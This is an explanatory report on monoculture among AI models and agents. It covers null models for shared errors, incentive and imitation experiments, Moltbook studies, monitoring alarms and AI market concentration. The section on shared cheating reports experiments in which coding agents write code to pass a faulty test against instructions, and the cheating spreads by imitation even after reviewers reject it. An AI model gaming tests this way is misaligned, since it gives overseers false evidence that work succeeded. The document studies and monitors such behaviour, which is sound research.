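In their first experiment, Jo and colleagues applied several null models to the same data. The data were 72 language models' answers to 14,042 questions from the Helm leaderboard and 451 language models' answers to 11,994 questions from Hugging Face. The nulls were the baseline of Kim and colleagues, CAPA's null, an IRT model in which all questions are equally difficult, and an IRT model in which difficulty varies. The two IRT models differ only in difficulty, so comparing them isolates its effect.

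Under the first three null models, the AI models looked substantially correlated. Allowing difficulty to vary removed most of that correlation. On Helm the apparent monoculture virtually disappeared, and the correlation changed sign for some pairs of models. On Hugging Face it shrank, but a clear pattern remained. The results were similar whether the analysis used whole questions or single answer options. The option-level analysis matters because a null model that treats each option separately can also account for a wrong option that all the models tend to choose.

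A slightly negative correlation can come from the method itself, even if two models don't avoid each other's mistakes. The researchers estimate each question's difficulty from the same answers they then compare with it, so the residuals on each question tend to cancel out. If they cancelled exactly, the average correlation among 72 equally variable models would be about −0.014 even with no real relationship between them. The same effect biases the method slightly towards finding no monoculture.

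The experiment undermines the claim that the 60% match rate on Helm shows a general monoculture. It affects comparisons between pairs of models less, because hard questions raise agreement for every pair. Difficulty therefore can't easily explain why text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3 matched on nearly all their wrong answers when other accurate models didn't.

### Null models that are too simple or too rich

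If the null model is simple enough, monoculture appears almost everywhere. For example, G and H each have a chance of being right that is 0.3 above average on easy questions and 0.3 below it on hard ones. The product of their shifts is 0.09 in both cases, so the covariance between their results is also 0.09, which is a correlation of 0.375. Any two competent agents will show some of this correlation on any test whose questions vary in difficulty.

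At the other extreme, a rich enough null model can explain away any agreement. Consider the firm whose five invoice checkers have identical blind spots. Its analyst could divide false invoices into two types, one that fools every checker and one that fools none. Once the type is known, each checker's result is certain, so one checker's result gives no further information about the others. The five are then statistically independent given the type, and excess agreement is zero, even though they still have identical blind spots.

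Jo and colleagues prove that this trick always works. One can define a type of question for each possible combination of right and wrong answers across the models, and the models will be independent given the type. Five checkers need at most 32 types, and the 72 Helm models could need up to 2⁷², or nearly five billion trillion.

More plausible null models also reduce the leftover correlations. IRT can give each AI model several abilities instead of one, such as one for mathematics and another for reading. Jo and colleagues fitted versions with up to 64 abilities, almost one for every AI model on Helm, and the leftover correlations shrank towards zero on both leaderboards.

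A better fit therefore doesn't prove that a null model is better. Jo and colleagues argue that evaluators have to decide on theoretical grounds what the null model may explain away. That decision is hard to make for difficulty, because this kind of analysis counts a question as "hard" if most of the models get it wrong. The fitted difficulty is the same whether they get it wrong because the subject is difficult or because they all learned the same falsehood from the same web pages.

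The right choice also depends on who will use the result. A firm that relies on a panel of agents should look at the raw figures for how often they are all wrong at once, because an error caused by a hard question does as much harm as one caused by a shared flaw. But the firm needs the null model to decide what to do about these errors, since replacing one agent with a different one will help if the agents share a flaw particular to them, but not if the questions are hard for all agents.

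### Why a group of similar models can look independent

In a second experiment, Jo and colleagues varied which models they compared. The estimates were least reliable when the models were most alike, which is a problem for anyone trying to detect a monoculture this way. The similarity within a group of similar models appeared only when the researchers added different models.

In the invoice example, each invoice fools either all five checkers or none, so an IRT model fitted to their results alone will estimate that some invoices are extremely hard and the rest extremely easy. The fitted probabilities are then close to 0 or 1, the residuals are close to 0, and the five identical checkers look independent. Now add five equally accurate checkers of another kind, and take an invoice that fools all of the first five and none of the new ones. If *a* is fixed at 1, the fitted chance of catching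 it is about 50%. Each of the original checkers therefore has a residual of −0.5, and the product for any two of them is 0.25, which shows their similarity.

Jo and colleagues also prove a version of this. They define an index of variety, h, which is large when both the models and the questions differ from one another in every respect that the null model tracks. If the fitted probabilities are off by a small amount ε, the fitted abilities and difficulties are off by at most a constant times ε ÷ √h. Quadrupling h halves this limit if everything else is held fixed. When h is very small, the data hardly constrain the fitted abilities and difficulties.

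So a provider that tested only its own models for excess agreement might well find none. A monitor that tested only the market leaders could also find none if the leaders had all become similar.

### How Jo and colleagues read the two leaderboards

Jo and colleagues recommend that evaluators first choose and justify a set of reasonable null models and a varied set of models and questions, using what they know about who built each model and how. Evaluators should then compare the results under all of the null models. They can defend a conclusion that holds under all of them, but if the conclusion changes, they should look for an explanation in the structure of the data.

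Their own conclusion did change, so they took that last step by fitting an IRT model with two abilities to each leaderboard and looking at where the AI models fell.

On Helm, the models lay more or less along a line that followed overall accuracy, so a single ability describes them well. Jo and colleagues don't conclude from this that the models are independent. If similar training had produced all of them, the data would include no differently trained models to compare them with, as with the five invoice checkers. They suggest adding other models, such as open ones, to find out whether the Helm models share failures that the added models don't. Until someone does this, we can't tell from the Helm results whether the models are independent.

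The Hugging Face models formed two clusters that had little to do with accuracy. The clusters corresponded better to who had contributed the models and which families they belonged to. A breakdown of accuracy by type of question didn't support the alternative explanation that some models specialise in mathematics and others in reading. A null model with two abilities would account for the clusters without monoculture, but the second "ability" would mostly be common origin, which is one of the things a search for monoculture is meant to find. Jo and colleagues therefore reject that null model for Hugging Face and conclude that some monoculture exists there.

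This reading is sensible, but it depends on a judgement about whether shared ancestry is an ordinary reason for agreement. Someone who thinks it is could accept the richer null model and report no monoculture from the same numbers.

### People as the baseline

Most of what agents produce is free text, and Jo and colleagues say it is unclear what a suitable null model for it would look like. An alternative is to ask whether agents agree more than people do, as Wu and colleagues did when they compared generated book reviews with human ones. They warn, though, that choosing which attributes to compare is subjective.

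The choice of people also matters, because recruits who all follow the same written instructions may agree more than people left to themselves. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, avoided this by taking 2,523 sets of highlights, covering 120 documents, from a website where people had made them for their own purposes. They asked 18 models from 11 companies to rank the sentences of each document by importance, and kept the top fifth.

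Their median document had 70 sentences, so each reader or model named 14. Two readers shared about 4.1 sentences, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 shared 8.7. Much of this overlap reflects a common preference for sentences in certain places, just as G and H's overlap reflected difficulty. Nakayashiki and Watanabe estimated how much by repeatedly swapping each chosen sentence for another of similar position and length. Position and length accounted for 5.9 of the 8.7 sentences the models shared, leaving an excess of 2.8. For the readers, the excess was 0.6.

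These two models are an extreme pair. The median pair of models in the panel had an excess of 9.3% of the sentences named, compared with 4.0% for two readers, and the smallest models agreed with one another about as much as readers did. The comparison also overstates the readers' independence. Each model's set contained its top choices, but readers don't rank their marks, so when a reader had marked too many sentences, the researchers selected from them at random. When they treated the models the same way, the excess for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 fell from 20.3% to 12.2%, still three times the human figure.

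A more basic difference is that the models had an instruction and the readers had none. When Nakayashiki and Watanabe told a model to predict what readers would mark, instead of choosing what was important, its agreement with its original choices was only 39% of its usual agreement with itself. Some of that drop may be because the model did the new task less well, but agents with different jobs could plausibly agree much less than models given the same prompt.

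Comparing agents with people is different from comparing them with a statistical baseline that assumes independence. People who went to the same schools and read the same newspapers share errors too, so agents could be no more alike than people and still be far from independent. Human results can still help show whether shared errors come from difficulty. If people find a question easy and every model gets it wrong, the mistake is probably not due to difficulty alone.

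### The rival fear

Some researchers worry about the opposite of monoculture, model multiplicity, in which many models are about equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose two models each judge 80 out of 100 loan applicants correctly. If they make the same 20 mistakes, they never disagree. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree about 32 applicants on average, and if they have no mistakes in common, they disagree about 40. For many of the applicants they disagree about, the decision depends on which model the bank bought.

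Monoculture leaves a rejected person with nowhere else to go because the models agree, while multiplicity makes the decision look arbitrary because they disagree. A strict monoculture rules out multiplicity, so Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, tested for both in the same data. They gave six prediction tasks to 50 language models, from small open models to leading commercial ones, with four variations of the prompt. Their code repository, socialfoundations' *Monoculture and Multiplicity*, shows that they selected models whose accuracy was within five percentage points of the best. Otherwise, inaccurate models would have caused much of the disagreement.

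One task was to predict a person's income from US census data. Gorecki and Hardt adapted software for this that Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner described in *Evaluating Language Models as Risk Scores* (2024). The software writes out a table row as a text prompt and converts the model's response into a risk score. It can also change the prompt's layout or the order of the facts about the person.

Gorecki and Hardt's results fell between the two accounts. The models were similar, but they rarely all failed the same person. Even a single model's predictions changed somewhat with the wording of the prompt, so two firms that buy the same model won't necessarily make all the same decisions.

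How rare it is for every model to reject the same person depends on the task and the number of models, though, since a single dissenter prevents it. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) found more exclusion in a simulated hiring task, where ten open models from ten providers chose which of two applicants to interview in 76 occupations. The study tested each model after its initial training on text and again after post-training, which turns it into a usable assistant. The rate at which all ten models rejected the same applicant rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% after it. As a rough comparison, ten models choosing independently at random would all reject a given applicant about 0.1% of the time, and ten exact copies would do so about half the time.

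Some of this rise is not harmful monoculture, because post-training made the models better at matching skills and experience to the job, and ten good recruiters will also turn down the same weak applicant. Bone and colleagues could partly separate better judgment from harmful monoculture because they presented the same qualifications under different names and graduation dates, so any change in the decision came from the applicant's apparent race, sex or age. They concluded that skills and degrees probably drove most of the added agreement. But post-training also made the models 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants, and eight of the ten moved in that direction. Changing one detail at a time avoids much of the argument about null models, because the difficulty of the case stays fixed.

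A wide choice of equally good models also does not guarantee that a person rejected by one will be accepted by another. *Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons why this hope has not been met. Structural biases can make all the equally good models rate some qualified people as inherently risky, and decision makers normally just pick the people with the lowest risk scores. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) considers a controlled amount of multiplicity desirable where sameness is a greater worry than arbitrariness, but notes that the public remains sceptical of deliberate randomness in decisions.

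### What a monitor should publish

An alarm based on one number, such as "these agents have an error correlation of 0.4", is impossible to check. G and H would nearly set it off, though their correlation of 0.375 falls to 0 after allowing for difficulty. The version of the pair that shared 64 errors on hard questions is much more worrying, because its correlation is 0.69 before allowing for difficulty and still 0.5 after. A monitor should at least publish both figures and state what else the null model could explain away.

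Outsiders also need the agents' individual answers so that they can fit a different null model. They need to know which foundation model each agent uses, where the monitor knows it, and how the monitor chose the agents and questions. Without these details, nobody could tell a varied population from one like the invoice checkers.

The monitor should also show that its method gives an excess agreement of about zero when an agent is compared with random choices. Nakayashiki and Watanabe found a serious error this way. An earlier version of their procedure sometimes replaced two different sentences with the same one, which made the random sets too small and the estimate of chance agreement too low. They noticed because a crude method of choosing sentences seemed to have excess agreement with random choices, which can only happen by luck. After they fixed the error, all six comparisons with random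 choices came within 0.6 percentage points of zero. To see how high excess agreement can get in practice, a monitor can run the same agent twice. GPT-5.4's excess agreement with itself was only 27.2%, so the 20.3% between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 is larger than it looks.

A monitor's settings can affect its results as much as mistakes can. Nakayashiki and Watanabe tried stricter and looser definitions of "similar position and length", and that pair of models agreed more than two readers did by between 6.8 and 25.3 percentage points, depending on the definition. A monitor with an alarm threshold of 10 points could have triggered or silenced the alarm by changing that one setting. It should therefore fix its settings and thresholds before it collects the data, and put them on record. Nakayashiki and Watanabe registered their main predictions in advance and reported the ones that failed.

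If a monitor publishes its questions and thresholds, providers could train their models on the questions and game the thresholds. The monitor could instead give both to an independent auditor before testing, then publish them once it has moved on to a new set.

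## Did the agents start alike, or did they copy one another?

Agents can converge because they had similar training, because they respond to the same incentives, or because they imitate one another. A measure of excess agreement can't separate these causes, since a shared mistake looks the same whether two agents learned it in training or one copied it from the other. The remedy depends on the cause. Running some agents on a different model helps against shared training, but it may do little about instructions that reward agreement or a message board that spreads one bad idea to every agent.

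Experiments can separate the causes by changing one condition at a time. In the simplest case, the results would look like this:

| Main cause | Agents kept apart | Reward changed, agents still apart | Agents put in contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared training | Already alike | Little change | Little change |
| Incentives | Depends on the reward | More or less alike | Little further change |
| Imitation | Not especially alike | Little change | More alike |

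If shopping agents all choose the same carrier on the first day of a market, before any has seen another's choice, they can't have copied one another. In most real populations, agents will agree partly because they started alike and partly because they copied one another.

### Shared training

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) studied markets in which language models bet on answers to questions. An answer's price serves as the crowd's estimate of the probability that it is correct. The crowd does better than its members only if their errors partly cancel out.

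In one experiment, four small open models each answered the same questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, in several separate runs. Each question offered one right and one wrong answer. Two runs of the same model had an average error correlation of 0.68, which makes ten such agents equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters by the effective-number formula. Runs of different models had an average correlation of 0.40, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 2.2. No run had access to another's answers, so none of this similarity came from copying.

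Begin and colleagues also had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B trade with one another, and each copy saw the current price before it bet. The correlation in these markets was 0.70, compared with 0.59 and 0.65 in two experiments where Llama answered outside the market. Seeing the price may have made the agents slightly more alike, but most of the similarity was there before they traded. The market of ten was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent at 70.2%, and a market of 40 did about as well as a market of five.

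The error correlation between copies of one model measures how consistently that model repeats its own mistakes. Suppose two models each get 70% of questions right. One has a 30% chance of error on every question, and the other always misses the same 30% of the questions. Copies of the first model have an error correlation of 0, so a majority vote among many of them would nearly always be right. Copies of the second have a correlation of 1, so a majority vote among them would still be right on only 70% of the questions.

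This distinction affects how to read the study's main claim, that preference training causes monoculture. Preference training adjusts a model to favour the answer that raters preferred in each pair. Begin and colleagues compared each model before and after this step. In Tulu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the smaller version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the larger one. In a model from Princeton it rose from 0.18 to 0.64, but the earlier version was right only 54% of the time, and a model that is mostly guessing will have scattered errors.

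This is good evidence that preference training makes copies of a model err together, but not that it brings different models closer. The training may just make each model answer more consistently, like the imaginary model that always misses the same questions. A change of settings can also alter the correlation. When Begin and colleagues raised the "temperature", which controls how random a model's choice of words is, from 0.3 to 1.0, the correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.54 and accuracy hardly changed. Better evidence that different models converge comes from Bone and colleagues, who found that shared rejections rose after post-training, which usually includes preference training.

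The market study doesn't adjust any of its correlations for question difficulty, and questions about popular misconceptions could mislead many models at once. Copies of a model can also be made less alike than they are by default. Giving ten copies of Llama different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, reduced their correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without clearly reducing accuracy.

### Rewards for matching and for differing

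*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) used a simple game to separate the effect of incentives from that of shared training. Sixteen language models and 301 people answered 12 open questions, such as naming a city or a colour. Some participants only had to give a valid answer, some were rewarded for matching an unseen partner, and some were rewarded for differing from one. People could win a dollar, while the models' reward was only a sentence in the prompt. Partners never communicated, so they could not copy one another.

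The agreement rate is the chance that two randomly chosen responses are the same. If a model names Paris in 30 of its 50 runs and Tokyo in the other 20, its agreement rate with itself is (30 × 29 + 20 × 19) ÷ (50 × 49), or 51%. The average rates were:

| | No reward for either | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
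| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

The column without a reward shows how alike the participants were to begin with, and the changes along each row show the effect of incentives. Incentives led the models to change their answers, rather than just repeat their favourites more often. When asked for a positive number, they chose 1 in about 6% of responses without a reward and in 79% when they had to match, presumably because 1 is an obvious choice for matching.

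The prompts that rewarded matching or differing also told the models to think thoroughly, but the prompt without a reward didn't. When Ballestero and colleagues added that instruction to the prompt without a reward, copies of the same model agreed only 45% of the time. So the reward for matching had a larger effect than the table suggests, and the reward for differing had a smaller one.

Identical agents struggle to give different answers because they can all have the same idea about how to be different. If two copies of a model both avoid Paris and look for somewhere obscure, they may well choose the same town. The models' written reasoning showed that they often looked for unusual answers, but copies of Gemma 3 27B still agreed 93% of the time. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy reduced agreement by only two percentage points.

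When asked to list up to 100 valid answers and pick one at random, copies of the same model agreed 12% of the time and different models agreed 3% of the time. So the models could produce much more variety than they did when given only a reward for differing.

In some markets, firms do better when their agents act differently. In a numerical example from Ballestero and colleagues, two firms use agents to screen the same applicants, half of whom are highly productive. If one agent relies on CVs and the other on reference letters, 73% of each firm's recruits are highly productive. If both rely on the same source, the share is 69%. The experiment suggests that agents running on the same model would often fail to choose different sources, even if both firms wanted them to, although its task, naming cities, is very different from screening applicants.

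### Conventions and majorities

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied what happens when agents can learn from one another's choices. In the study, 24 copies of a model played a naming game in pairs. Each agent in a pair picked a letter from a list of ten, and both gained points if they matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five games, but its prompt didn't mention the larger group.

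At first the agents rarely chose the same letter. With three of the four models tested, the whole group was using one letter by about the 15th round, and the fourth model took longer. Different groups running on the same model sometimes settled on different letters, so training alone didn't determine the outcome.

Training did affect which letters usually won, but the effect didn't show in the agents' first choices. In a version with only the letters Q and M, new agents running on Llama 3.1 70B chose M 50.8% of the time, which is no clear preference. By their third game they chose it 56.3% of the time. The difference came from how they reacted to failure. After failing with M and then Q, agents went back to M 85% of the time, but after failing with Q and then M, they went back to Q only 45% of the time. This gave M a small lead, which grew because it made M more likely to succeed in later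 games. A monitor that tested these agents only in isolation would find no preference, even though the preference came from the model they all shared.

Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other letter. The share of these agents needed to overturn an established convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), a follow-up, found that interaction can strengthen a model's preferences, override them or create new ones. It also found that the outcome doesn't change steadily with group size, so a trial with ten agents may be a poor guide to what a thousand will do.

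The naming game rewards matching, so it mixes imitation with incentives. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, took the reward away. They told an agent what every other agent in its group currently thought about a two-sided question, asked which side it supported, and then repeated this with another agent. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, one formula described the answers well in nearly all cases:

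chance of supporting side A = ½ × (1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

Here h is the agent's own leaning towards A, β is how strongly the agent follows the majority, and m is side A's lead in the group, from -1 if everyone supports B to 1 if everyone supports A. The function tanh converts any number to a value between -1 and 1.

A hypothetical agent with h = 0.1 and β = 2 supports A about 60% of the time when the group is evenly divided (m = 0). If nine out of ten agents support B (m = -0.8), it supports A only about 6% of the time. A group of such agents could therefore stay almost unanimous for B for a long time, even though each leans towards A.

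De Marzo and colleagues found that more than 60% of the opinion pairs they tested with Gemma 3 27B could get stuck in this way. In one run, they added 35 stubborn supporters of one side to a group of 50 ordinary agents. The group changed sides and didn't change back when the stubborn agents left. Monitoring that started afterwards would detect the agreement but find no evidence of the agents that caused it.

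### Shared reasoning and shared cheating

Contact can also make agents more alike by correcting their mistakes. In *Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring*, Sakib and Das (2026) had two models answer multiple-choice questions separately, then gave each one the other's reasoning and asked it to answer again. On cybersecurity questions, Phi-3 corrected 20 wrong answers and changed only one right answer to a wrong one. Its accuracy rose from 60% to 93%, the same as its partner's. On networking questions, Gemma-2 corrected five answers but changed six from right to wrong. The study is small, with about 60 to 110 questions in each subject, and both models date from 2024.

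Some of those corrections might have happened just because the agents tried again. *Beyond Final Accuracy* (2026) describes a suitable control, in which each agent's original answer is saved and the agent revises it once with another agent's message and once without. Only the difference between the two revisions is due to the message.

The most detailed evidence of imitation concerns cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past a test, so an honest agent had to fail it or report it. Vaid varied what the agents could see of one another's work in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents.

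When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Imitation explains only part of the rise from 7% to 94%, because the team instructions also said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents that saw no example of cheating, 30 of 68 cheated when given that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 without it. In another experiment, 44% of agents cheated when the record contained no accepted cheats, and 96% did when it contained one. So the promise of acceptance probably accounts for roughly 40 percentage points of the rise, and the teammate's example for about 50.

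Cheats could spread even after a reviewer caught them. An AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat cheated anyway. Agents could still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, especially before a cheat was marked as accepted in the record.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and set up one agent in each network to cheat. Each agent could see the code of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

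Comparing neighbours gives weaker evidence than the team experiments, because agents near a cheater may have differed from the others in what else they saw. In a separate test, for instance, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, though they had no cheat to copy. The spread of cheating also seems to depend on the task, since none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the networks' second problem.

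How readily agents copy also depends on the model. One accepted cheat raised the rate of cheating from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials. Shared training can therefore matter even when imitation is the immediate cause of similar behavior, because agents running on the same model will be about equally inclined to copy.

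The causes are harder to separate outside the laboratory. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case in which cheating seems to have spread through a message board that agents were unlikely to find unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, launched in January 2026, is a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote. Outside researchers can't decide who talks to whom there, so they have had to look for controls in the data.

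Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested whether agents become more like those they interact with. Whenever an agent commented on a post, they compared the agent's 20 posts before the comment with its 20 posts after it, to see whether their meaning had moved closer to that of the post. They repeated the calculation with a random post from the same day that the agent had not commented on. The results were nearly the same, so they found no sign of imitation. They also checked whether agents moved towards the kinds of post that had earned them votes, and the result was about the same when they shuffled the votes at random.

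Some of the forums on Moltbook have nevertheless become more uniform. In *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) followed 42 forums over 100 days. Posts became clearly more similar in 12 forums and less similar in eight, while the platform as a whole grew more varied. But agents that stayed for a long time didn't change how they wrote. Newcomers tended to resemble the forum from the time they joined, and agents that fitted in stayed active for longer.

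This process, called sorting, is easy to mistake for imitation because both make a group more uniform over time. A monitor can tell them apart by following the same agents throughout.

*Form Without Function* (2026) found that posting volume and upvoting changed when the agents' instructions did, but a flattering tone and a uniform vocabulary persisted, which suggests that the tone and vocabulary come from the underlying models. All these findings call for caution because people may be directing some of the agents. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) cites evidence that only a minority of Moltbook's active agents are genuinely autonomous.

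### Alarms that run over time

Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, developed an alarm for agent populations with places like Moltbook in mind, though they tested it on simulated groups. They adapted the control chart, which factories use to notice when a process has gone wrong. It tracks a number over time and raises an alarm when the number leaves a band around its usual value:

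alarm limits = baseline average ± k × baseline standard deviation

Here the number summarises how the whole group answers a fixed set of questions. A larger k gives fewer false alarms but misses more real changes. If ordinary variation follows a bell curve, a daily check produces about 17 false alarms a year with k = 2 and about one a year with k = 3.

The baseline can be fixed or moving. In one simulation, five agents answered 50 questions, and the correct answers to ten of them changed from time to time. The agents learned the new answers from one another, as they should. A chart with a fixed baseline from early in the simulation kept raising false alarms about this learning. A chart that used the previous 200 steps as its baseline mostly avoided these false alarms. However, a moving baseline can shift along with a slow harmful change, so the chart can miss it.

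An alarm of this kind means only that the group's answers have changed. They may have become more uniform or more varied, and better or worse. To detect convergence, a monitor should chart a measure of shared error and compare it with suitable controls.

### A detection procedure

Suppose a firm has 60 agents that judge whether suppliers' claims are true. They work in ten groups of six, and each group has its own message board. The firm tests the agents on 200 old claims it already knows to be true or false, using fresh copies each time so that none remembers an earlier test. The numbers are invented. For simplicity, each agent gets 40 claims wrong in every test, so two agents whose errors were independent would share eight errors on average (200 × 0.2 × 0.2).

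1. **Measure the agents in isolation.** Each agent judges the claims alone, once with plain instructions and once with its normal work instructions, which say that a verdict counts only if the group agrees.
2. **Let them interact.** The agents judge the claims, discuss them on their group's board and then judge them again.
3. **Compare with disconnected and shuffled groups.** The firm repeats the second step with the boards switched off. It also compares agents from different groups, which have all had discussions but not with each other.

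| Test | Errors shared by an average pair | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Expected if independent | 8 | 0 |
| Alone, plain instructions | 16 | 0.25 |
| Alone, work instructions | 18 | 0.31 |
| Second attempt, boards off | 18 | 0.31 |
| Boards on, different groups | 19 | 0.34 |
| Boards on, same group | 27 | 0.59 |

The rise from 8 to 16 shared errors comes from shared training or from hard claims, and the firm would need a better null model to separate the two. The work instructions add two shared errors, and a second attempt adds none. Agents in the same group share eight more errors than agents in different groups, which is the best estimate of the effect of contact. This breakdown is rough because the causes can reinforce each other. For example, contact might do less harm if the instructions didn't reward agreement.

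4. **Set a threshold from the controls.** With the boards off, the groups exist only on paper, so any gap between same-group and different-group pairs is due to chance. The firm runs this control 200 times, with new samples of claims and agents assigned to groups at random, and the gap exceeds three errors in only two of the runs. A threshold of three would therefore give a false alarm in about 1% of checks. The measured gap of eight is far above it.

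*Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) shows why the false-alarm rate should be set before detectors are compared. It limited two detectors to false alarms on at most 5% of clean runs. The detector that tracked the overall pattern of agents' decisions gave a median warning of 65 steps before a violation became visible, while the one that counted only prohibited decisions gave 12. The test was designed to make the pattern change first, so the result doesn't show how much warning a real system would give.

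Even at a 1% false alarm rate, the firm would get about 146 false alarms a year if it made 40 such checks every day. Acting only when the same check raises an alarm two days in a row would cut that to one or two a year, provided that chance errors on one day don't carry over to the next, but it would also delay the response to a real problem by a day. Li, Han and colleagues tested 42 forums and would have expected about two to show a change by chance at the usual 5% significance level, so they corrected for the number of tests.

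5. **Track the change.** The firm repeats the tests every month, with the boards on and off, and follows the same agents throughout. New kinds of paperwork or an update to the model would affect both versions, so they needn't change the gap between them. If the gap grows, contact is the likely cause. This comparison adapts to ordinary change without relying on a moving baseline.

The gap doesn't show a change that makes all the agents more alike, whether or not they talk. An updated model might raise the number of errors shared in isolation from 16 to 24 and leave the gap at eight. To catch such a change when it happens slowly, the firm should also compare each new isolated result with its first one. It could investigate whenever the figure passes 20, say, even if it has never risen by more than one error in a month.

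## How concentrated is the market for AI agents?

Tests like these cover one firm's agents. A monitor needs market shares to find out how many other firms depend on the same provider. Most published estimates put the market above the level that US competition authorities call highly concentrated, but they differ widely because some count users or website visits and others measure the amount of text or money. Most also calculate shares by brand, although many brands run on models from the same few companies.

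### Measuring concentration

The concentration ratio is the combined market share of the largest three or four firms. It is easy to understand, but it doesn't show how those firms divide their share. Take two hypothetical markets with four firms each:

| Market shares | Three-firm ratio | HHI | Effective number of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 90% | 3,000 | 3.3 |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 90% | 5,200 | 1.9 |

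The three largest firms hold 90% of both markets, although the second has one dominant firm. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) picks up the difference because it squares each share before adding, which gives large firms more weight:

HHI = 40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

The effective number of firms, 10,000 ÷ HHI, is the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same HHI. Dividing the HHI by 10,000 gives the chance that two randomly chosen sales went to the same firm, which is 30% in the first market and 52% in the second.

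US competition authorities use the HHI to judge mergers. For example, if the two smallest firms in the first market merged, the HHI would rise from 3,000 to 3,400. Under the authorities' 2023 guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its HHI is above 1,800, which falls between the values for five and six equal firms. The threshold in the 2010 guidelines was 2,500, the value for four equal firms, as Akimitsu (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence*. An HHI above the threshold is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove harm, since a firm may have won its share by selling a better product.

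### What the estimates count

France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, published Opinion 26-A-05 on AI agents in July 2026. In its summary, *AI agents*, the authority reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together hold more than 84% of the market. PPC Land, a marketing news site, traces the figure to worldwide data for May 2026 from Sensor Tower, a company that estimates app and website use. Neither page gives the three companies' separate shares, but the HHI would be lowest if each had 28%. It must therefore be at least 2,352 (3 × 28²), which is highly concentrated by the US standard.

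The 84% appears to be a share of users. It probably reflects people using chatbots such as ChatGPT more than agents working inside companies, because the authority counts writing emails and making images as uses of AI agents.

Statcounter's *ChatGPT falls to all-time low* (2026) puts ChatGPT's share of chatbot referrals at 76.85% in April 2026, down from 84.21% a year earlier, with Google's Gemini second at 9%. Statcounter, a web analytics company, counts a referral when someone visits a website by clicking a link in a chatbot. A chatbot that shows more links will therefore have a larger share, and an agent that finishes a task without sending anyone to a website won't be counted. Statcounter also leaves out Grok, xAI's chatbot.

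ChatGPT's lead is smaller in visits to the chatbots themselves. Salience, a marketing agency, cites estimates from the analytics company Similarweb that ChatGPT's share of these visits fell from about 76% in June 2025 to 52% in May 2026. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) reports a similar fall. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), which uses Similarweb data on the seven largest chatbots, puts ChatGPT at 56.6%, Gemini at 24.7% and Claude at 11.7% in October 2026. These figures exclude phone apps, where ChatGPT's share was lower still. Fortune (2026) cites estimates from the data company Apptopia that ChatGPT's app share fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% in early 2026, while Gemini's rose from 14.7% to 25.2%.

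None of these figures cover agents that call a model directly from a company's own software. For that market, Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimated that the HHI fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026. OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%, while the Chinese company DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13% within 18 months. Du calls the market moderately concentrated, but this relies on the old threshold of 2,500 for high concentration, and the market is still highly concentrated under the current threshold.

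Du also concludes that the market is correcting itself, which would make action by competition authorities less urgent. But the HHI fell by 1,343 points in the first year, 925 in the second and only 204 in the third, so the correction may be nearly over. The exact figures are also uncertain, because Du had no sales data and estimated the shares from proxies. In Du's data the four largest firms hold 81% of the market, while in the earlier estimate for business customers three companies hold 88%. These figures can't both be right if they describe the same market, but Du's may include more of DeepSeek's customers.

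The lowest estimate is an HHI of 1,149, which Akimitsu calculated from providers' shares of usage on OpenRouter on 20 July 2026. OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes requests from developers' software to more than 400 models. The largest provider had 19% of usage that day.

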